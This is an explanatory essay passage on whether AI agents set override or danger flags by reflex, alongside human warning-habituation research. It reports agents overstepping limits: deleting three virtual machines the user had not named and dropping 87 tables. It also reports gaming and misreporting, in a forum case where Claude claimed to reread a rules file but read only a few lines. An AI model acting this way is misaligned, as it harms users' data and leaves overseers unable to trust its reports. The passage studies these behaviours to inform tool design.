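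In the habituation experiment, 872 people had five minutes to answer as many dialogs as they could. At first only the "yes" button worked, and the important field showed only a count of the dialogs they had dismissed. After two and a half minutes in most versions, the field changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early". Only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog pressed "no" the first time they could, and about 60% never did.

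The yellow lettering worked well when people first saw it, but after many repetitions it was no better than the ordinary dialog. A toolmaker who tests an alarming new design only once per person could easily overestimate how well it works. The designs that forced people to wait or act did much better, although some people may have looked for another button simply because these dialogs were annoying.

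*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo et al., 2014) varied how many times people saw a dialog. With the ordinary dialog, heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Repetition had no such effect with the two designs that made people interact with the text. Making people wait works only if they use the time to read, but they can't type a field's contents without looking at it.

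People who look at the field can still make the wrong decision. In the installation experiment, 31 of the 96 people who had to type the fake publisher's name installed the software anyway, and 23 of those 31 could identify the name afterwards. People who had spotted the misspelling and still installed the software often said that their antivirus software would protect them. More attention to the dialog would not have corrected that false belief about the danger.

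These designs also slow people down, and typing was the slowest. People took a median of 37 seconds to complete the first mouse movement, but under five seconds with practice.

### Giving people something to lose

In most of these experiments, people lost nothing by ignoring a warning. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, therefore repeated part of the 2014 experiment and then added bonuses that people could lose. People earned a small bonus each time they clicked through a harmless warning, but lost all their bonuses if they clicked through a real one. The researchers paid everyone the maximum in the end. Across 1,236 participants, repetition again made people more careless, and the mouse movement again helped.

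The prospect of losing money made people significantly more careful, especially when each click earned more. They were also slightly more careful for a while after a first loss. So some of what looks like habituation may be people deciding how much attention a warning deserves. The result doesn't rule out habituation, because people with money at stake may concentrate harder on everything.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

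When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may show an alert about an allergy or a dangerous combination. It records whether the doctor goes ahead, so hospitals can directly measure how often doctors ignore warnings. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts.

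A doctor may override a warning for a good reason, such as knowing that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years or planning extra blood tests. The override rate includes these cases along with the mistakes, so a high rate doesn't by itself mean that doctors are careless.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a much stronger alert in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert all but blocked clinicians from ordering warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the alert or to ordinary practice.

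With the strong alert, clinicians gave up the order (didn't place it again within ten minutes) in 57% of cases, compared with 13.5% in ordinary practice. But the trial ended early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately.

This effect is one of the largest in the field, but the feature that produced the benefit also caused the harm. The main measure also counted every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug. The alert does little harm when the clinician has a good alternative, and another antibiotic will often do. When no other drug will do, a clinician facing a near-total block can only delay the treatment or find a way around the alert.

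### Why a flag on every deletion is mostly a false alarm

In the earlier example, every deletion requires a danger flag, and 20 of 1,000 deletions are mistaken. If the hosting company's own staff had to confirm each deletion, the request would be unnecessary 98% of the time. These studies suggest that staff would have good reason to stop reading it and would probably habituate to it as well.

Suppose instead that the server asked for confirmation only when a running service was using the volume, and that this was true of 18 of the mistaken deletions and 40 of the intended ones. Staff would then see 58 requests instead of 1,000, and about 31% of them would be for mistaken deletions. Two mistaken deletions would go through without a request, so the company would have to weigh that loss against closer attention to the other 18. The change would very likely be worthwhile if staff had been approving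 nearly all 1,000 requests without reading them.

The company could also include the service's name in the request, require staff to type "billing-live" instead of "yes", and offer to archive the volume. Studies of warnings provide some support for each feature, but none tested them together on deletions.

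## Whether models set flags by reflex

Someone who has to confirm a thousand deletions will probably stop reading the requests. An agent that writes `"confirm": true` a thousand times can't develop the habit in the same way, because its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour, stay the same from one deletion to the next. If models set danger flags by reflex, they must have picked this up in training or from the text in their context. Experiments show that models often make calls for superficial reasons, but none of these experiments tests a danger flag directly.

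### What the hypothesis predicts

A model sets a flag by reflex if its choice depends on whether the call needs the flag to succeed, not on whether the hazard applies. A tester can vary the two separately. Suppose the hosting company asks an agent to free disk space on one volume. The agent has already read a file listing that shows either old logs or live billing data. The deletion tool either requires `confirm` or works without it, and the schema states which. The figures below are invented and give the share of trials in which the agent sends a deletion with `"confirm": true`.

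| Model | Flag needed, old logs | Flag needed, live data | Flag not needed, old logs | Flag not needed, live data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Reflexive | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Reflexive, out of fixed habit | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The last row describes a model that adds the flag because it usually helps, even when the call would succeed without it. A model that writes `rm -rf` for every folder may be doing this. In both reflexive rows, the agent sets the flag as often for the billing data as for the old logs, so the flag doesn't filter out harmful calls.

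To test whether an agent sets a danger flag by reflex, the tester has to show it the hazard directly. If the agent has to look up a volume's contents and doesn't, the tester can't tell whether it set the flag by reflex or sincerely believed that the volume held old logs.

Nobody appears to have published this test for a danger flag. The available evidence is about similar behaviour: calling tools that don't fit the task, responding to automatic warnings, and switching off checks in code.

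### Three possible sources

The public code and documentation in models' training data contain many override flags. *hardening the override flag* (2026), a survey of such options in command-line tools, recounts a 2017 proposal to remove curl's short option `-k` and keep only the longer `--insecure`, which does the same thing. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, declined, arguing that people copy `-k` from Stack Overflow answers without reading it and would copy `--insecure` just as readily.

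A model trained on answers that include an override flag may learn the flag as part of the command. This is more like a programmer copying a snippet than like habituation, because habituation weakens an existing cautious response, and a model that first learned `curl -k` as the normal way to fetch a page never had that response.

**Training that rewards completed tasks.** Developers also train agents by letting them attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever succeeds. In a disposable test environment, a forced deletion that completes the task does no lasting damage, so the training rewards it. This is closer to how people form habits than to how they stop noticing repeated warnings. Training can also reward caution, as when OpenAI rewarded its coding models for leaving a user's edits alone. Outside the companies that do this training, no one knows how often it ordinarily rewards careless overrides.

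Before each call, an agent reads a record of what it has done so far in the session. If ten earlier calls included `--force` and all succeeded, that record may make the agent more likely to use the flag again.

Models can copy a call from this record even when the call failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models on fixed records of a session. Before a failed call appeared in the record, it was never the model's most likely next step. Afterwards, it was the most likely step on a large fraction of the test items. The correct call also became more likely, since it often differed from the failed one by a single argument, but the failed call gained more.

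This result suggests that copying could lead a model either to omit a danger flag or to set it. A small model whose deletion fails because `confirm` is missing might repeat the call without `confirm`. Copying would encourage use of the flag only once the record contained a call with it.

The record may also contain actions that the current model never chose, including several overrides in a row. *History Anchors* (2026) points out that a buggy planner, a different model or an attacker may have produced the earlier steps.

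This third source is the closest to human habituation, because behaviour changes within a session as similar events accumulate. But people's attention to warnings recovered only partly overnight in the brain-scan study, while a model recovers fully when it starts a new session with an empty record. The decline can continue across sessions only if the developer retrains the model, perhaps on logs that contain the overrides, or if some text carries over, such as a script or a file of notes.

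A setting on disk can have the same effect. Python's package installer, pip, has a `--break-system-packages` option that overrides a protection for the operating system's own copy of Python. *Hardening the override flag* explains that pip also accepts this option as an environment variable or a line in a configuration file. An agent that adds the line once switches off the protection for every later session, even for agents that would have been careful.

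### Calls that models make because they can fill in the fields

*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence of superficial tool use. It studies "structural alignment bias", a tendency to call a tool when details in the request fit its parameters, even though the tool can't serve the user's goal. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, but the only tool checks games for the Nintendo Switch. The request contains the title and region the tool takes as inputs, and the model often calls it when it should decline.

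Earlier tests had mostly paired requests with tools chosen at random. With random pairing, the five models in the study called the wrong tool in at most 0.16% of cases. When details in the request matched the wrong tool's parameters, they called it in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases. The researchers then added up to four more parameters, each with a matching detail in the request, and the highest rate rose to 90.4%.

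To test whether the fit between the tool's parameters and the request was the cause, Liu and colleagues replaced one parameter with another that the request didn't mention. The tool was no more useful than before, but Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls fell from 53% to 23%. To check whether the models were just reacting to similar wording, they also moved details from the parameters into the tool's description. This made the tool's text more like the request, but the rate of wrong calls fell.

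In one variation, they kept all the matching parameters and added one that the request didn't mention, and Qwen3-8B's rate fell only from 53% to 46%. The user's request doesn't supply a `confirm` field either, so adding one might make a model slightly less likely to call an unsuitable tool. However, the value of `confirm` is obvious, so the model can fill it in by itself. The study leaves this question open because it measured only whether the model began a tool call, not what it wrote in the fields.

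Some remedies reduced the rate of wrong calls. Letting Qwen3-14B reason before answering cut its rate from 51% to 29% on a subset of the questions. On another part of the data, an instruction to point out when no tool was suitable cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 52% to 34%. But when the researchers showed Qwen3-8B a complete example of a correct refusal, including the tool's definition and the request, the rate rose to 84%. They suggest that the example made the bias worse by giving the model one more case of a request fitting a tool. Toolmakers who add a worked example to teach caution should therefore check that it doesn't increase wrong calls.

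All of these are open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them on single calls, not long tasks. Size didn't help within that range, as the 32-billion-parameter model had the highest rate in its family. Further training on the researchers' own data cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 52% to about 2%, so the bias isn't inevitable in language models.

### Warnings that models obey when they shouldn't

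Developers tend to ignore warnings from static analysers, which are programs that look for dangerous patterns in code without running it, because so many of the warnings are false alarms. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) found that language models do nearly the opposite.

The researchers ran an analyser after each line a model wrote. If it raised an alert, their software deleted the line and added the alert to the model's instructions, along with a recommendation that the model was to follow only if it didn't conflict with the task. In one set of tasks, the model had to write a web server that accepted connections from outside its container, and the analyser raised an alert about the setting that allowed this. Of the 83 programs that had worked without the alert, the models removed the required setting from 79, and two of the three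 models removed it every time.

The models didn't act on every alert. Many tasks called for fetching web addresses supplied by users, and when a rule flagged this, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept the behaviour in 53.4% of cases.

On another set of tasks, a judge model rated 39% to 52% of the working programs that the analysers flagged as secure. That many false alarms would give a developer good reason to pay less attention. The experiment is evidence against the idea that models come out of training already ignoring warnings. It doesn't show what happens after hundreds of false alarms in one session, because the model started fresh on each program and was interrupted at most five times.

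A strong tendency to follow messages from tools could cause harmful calls as well as prevent them, because some error messages that block a command also give the option that overrides the block. One example, from *hardening the override flag*, is apt, which installs software on some Linux systems. When someone tries to remove an essential package at a terminal, the error doesn't mention the override. If the command includes `-y`, as automated commands usually do, the error gives the override, `--allow-remove-essential`. The survey describes the reader of such a message as an agent that treats error messages as instructions.

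People do this too. Until 2021, apt required anyone removing an essential package to type "Yes, do as I say!" In a Linus Tech Tips video, a user typed the phrase while trying to install the games program Steam, although apt's plan would remove the computer's desktop environment. Habit doesn't easily explain this, since few people ever see that prompt. Two weeks later, apt's developers replaced the prompt with an error.

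An agent that adds `--force` immediately after a refusal may be following the refusal message rather than a habit. If so, the toolmaker can fix the problem by changing the error message, which can be done in an afternoon, whereas the model's developer would have to fix a habit learned in training.

### Insecure settings in code that models write

Security libraries are another source of evidence, because a programmer can misuse them by copying a common but unsafe setting. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) cites early research in which 40% of 1,689 programs from GitHub's Copilot contained security flaws. A later study found misuse of Java's security functions in about 70% of programs from ChatGPT.

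In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) gave the same Java tasks to newer models. Among programs that compiled and used the right functions, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's contained a misuse, compared with 58.5% of those by the older Llama 3.3 70B. They looked for misuses such as fixed passwords, predictable random values and faulty certificate checks, which are largely the mistakes that human programmers make with such libraries. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so the 36.6% figure may overstate its usual rate.

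The researchers then supplied reference material with each task. Short notes worked best for GPT-5.5, each describing a misuse, its consequence and how to avoid it. When the model had these notes, Lu and colleagues found none of the known misuses in its 1,016 valid programs. The notes came from the same list of errors the researchers used to mark the programs, which made the test much easier. Still, GPT-5.5 often wrote the unsafe version without the notes, even though it could evidently write the safe one.

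We would expect this if the model reproduces the most familiar form of a function call. But the tasks were to write a small, self-contained program with a test routine, and a fixed password is often harmless in a demonstration. The model may have reasonably inferred that nobody would use the program to protect real data. Testing the reflex hypothesis would require varying whether the data was real, which the experiment didn't do.

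### Escape hatches in agents' code

TypeScript is a version of JavaScript that checks whether each value has the right type, such as a number where the code needs one. The keyword `any` turns off these checks for a value, so it is roughly equivalent to an override flag. A programmer who can't get past a type error can write `any` to make the error go away.

In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026) compared 545 type-related pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from agents with 269 from people. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize getting the code to compile over long-term safety.

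The ninefold difference could have several causes other than a reflex. The researchers don't report adjusting for the size of the pull requests. Agents also used more than twice as many kinds of advanced type features as people did, including ones that improve safety, as we would expect if their changes were larger or of a different sort. The agents also differed from one another. Cursor added `any` about two and a half times as often as it removed it, while GitHub's Copilot removed it more often than it added it.

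Agents may also have trouble with the types themselves. According to the programmer's blog post *shitty types*, an agent often gets the code running first, checks the types only at the end, and then tries repeatedly to fix the errors without making progress. Models also struggle to read complicated type definitions. An agent facing these problems might write `any` after a long and sincere effort to find the right type.

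`any` isn't a very dangerous flag, either. *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022), a study of human projects, found no significant link between avoiding `any` and having fewer bugs. An agent that uses `any` freely might be much more careful with a command that deletes a database.

For other escape hatches, the comparison with people is missing or inconclusive:

- **Unsafe Rust.** *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) used older models to translate C programs into Rust. When GPT-4-Turbo had extra reference material, the unsafe lines in one program fell from 114 to 1. The amount of unsafe code evidently depends a great deal on what the model has just read, but the study has no human translations to compare.
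- **Suppressed warnings.** Programmers can add a comment that makes a code checker skip a line. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) removed such comments from existing projects, together with redundant ones, and found that agents read about as much text as before. This measures the agents' effort, not whether they copy the comments they see.
- **Error handling.** *AIRA* (2026) recorded 61 problems with error handling in agents' files and 43 in people's, but people had more problems with background tasks (28 against 15). The agents' files came from 126 projects and the human ones from only 21, so a few unusual projects could have changed the result.

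### An agent that read ten lines

A forum post, *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, describes a confirmation that stopped being meaningful within a single session. A programmer had set up Claude to reread a file of coding rules from time to time. Claude was told to open the file before doing anything else and then write that it had reread it. It did both, but it used an option that limits how much of a file to read. Over seven occasions it read 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, leaving out most of the file.

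The programmer traced the change to a moment when the instruction had arrived twice in a row and a second full reading would have been pointless. Later readings stayed short, which roughly matches the prediction in the third source that one shortcut makes the next more likely.

It is also only one session. To explain the story to non-programmers, the post replaces the real rules with an imaginary rule against peanuts, which the agent then breaks. One commenter objected that the post doesn't establish that the agent broke any of the real rules. Another argued that an agent has to decide what deserves its attention, and that it is sensible to skim an order written in capital letters with no reason given. On that reading, the agent judged the instruction's value and may have been right.

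The case matters for tools that require a preview before a deletion, because the toolmaker can verify that the agent opened the preview but not how much of it the agent used. If the confirmation were tied to the plan, it would be harder for an agent to satisfy it after reading only part of the preview.

### Does `--force` carry over to other commands?

Some programmers who discuss tools for agents argue that routine use of `--force` is a hazard. In many tools the flag only skips a confirmation prompt, but in others it overrides a refusal that had a good reason. They argue that an agent used to adding `--force` to skip prompts will be more inclined to add it to override a refusal. They would rather give the harmless version a name such as `--yes`.

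The `--force` flag has different effects in different tools. In Git, it can discard a colleague's work. In Cursor's command-line agent, it switches on automatic approval, according to a reply to yush_g in *Yolo Mode for Read-only Commands?*. In Firebase's command-line tool, it bypasses prompts, according to the title of a change by the tool's developers, *Add force flag call-out for bypassing prompts*.

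None of the studies above tests whether the habit spreads from one tool to another. They make it plausible, since models copy from the session record and absorb common forms from training data. But repeating a whole call is a much narrower effect than carrying one option over from a monitoring tool to Git. Models are also trained on a great deal of material about Git, which might easily outweigh ten uses of an option with the same name in another tool.

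The programmers' claim about habits within a session would be easy to test. A tester could give one agent ten harmless tasks with a tool that requires `--force`, and give a second agent the same tasks with the option renamed `--yes`. Both would then have to push a change in Git after a colleague had pushed first, so that an ordinary push fails. If the first agent used `git push --force` clearly more often, the programmers would be right. Testing their concern about training would require a model trained on many such sessions, which only a few organisations could arrange.

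For a new tool, `--yes` is the better name whatever the result, because it describes the effect more accurately and takes no extra work. The lack of evidence matters more for an established tool, where renaming an option would break existing scripts.

### Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

An agent may set a flag on a harmful call for reasons other than reflex. It may have a false belief about the target. It may read the user's permission too broadly, as OpenAI concluded GPT-5.6 Sol did when it deleted three virtual machines the user hadn't named. Or it may recognise the risk and accept it to finish the task. Under each explanation, a different change would make the agent set the flag less often on harmful calls.

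| Explanation | What should reduce these calls | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Removing earlier overrides from the record, or retraining | Showing the agent that the data is live |
| Following the error message | Leaving the flag's name out of the refusal | Removing earlier overrides from the record |
| False belief | Showing the agent that the data is live | Hiding the flag's name |
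| Permission read too broadly | A request that lists what the agent may delete | More facts about what the data contains |
| Deliberate trade-off | Higher stakes, or an easy and safe alternative | Correcting facts that the agent already has |

These predictions are approximate, and two explanations can both be true of one call. For example, an agent that never checks its target will often have false beliefs about it. The public account of the agent that dropped 87 tables fits at least three rows, because it doesn't establish what the agent had read about the database or how it understood the request.

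Asking the agent for its reasons is a poor substitute for such tests. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models harmful requests along with a tool that fetches web pages. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal. The study tested harmful requests rather than accidents, but it shows that a model can make a call that contradicts what it writes. An agent could likewise write a careful paragraph about the risks of deleting vol-17 and, in the same step, make a call it would have made anyway.

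A toolmaker with good logs could test whether a reflex builds up during a session. If it does, the share of deletions that the agent confirms without first inspecting the volume should rise with each successful override and return to its starting level in a new session. But the agent may also inspect volumes less as it works because it already knows what they hold. To separate the two explanations, the toolmaker could look only at deletions of volumes that the agent hadn't yet encountered in that session.
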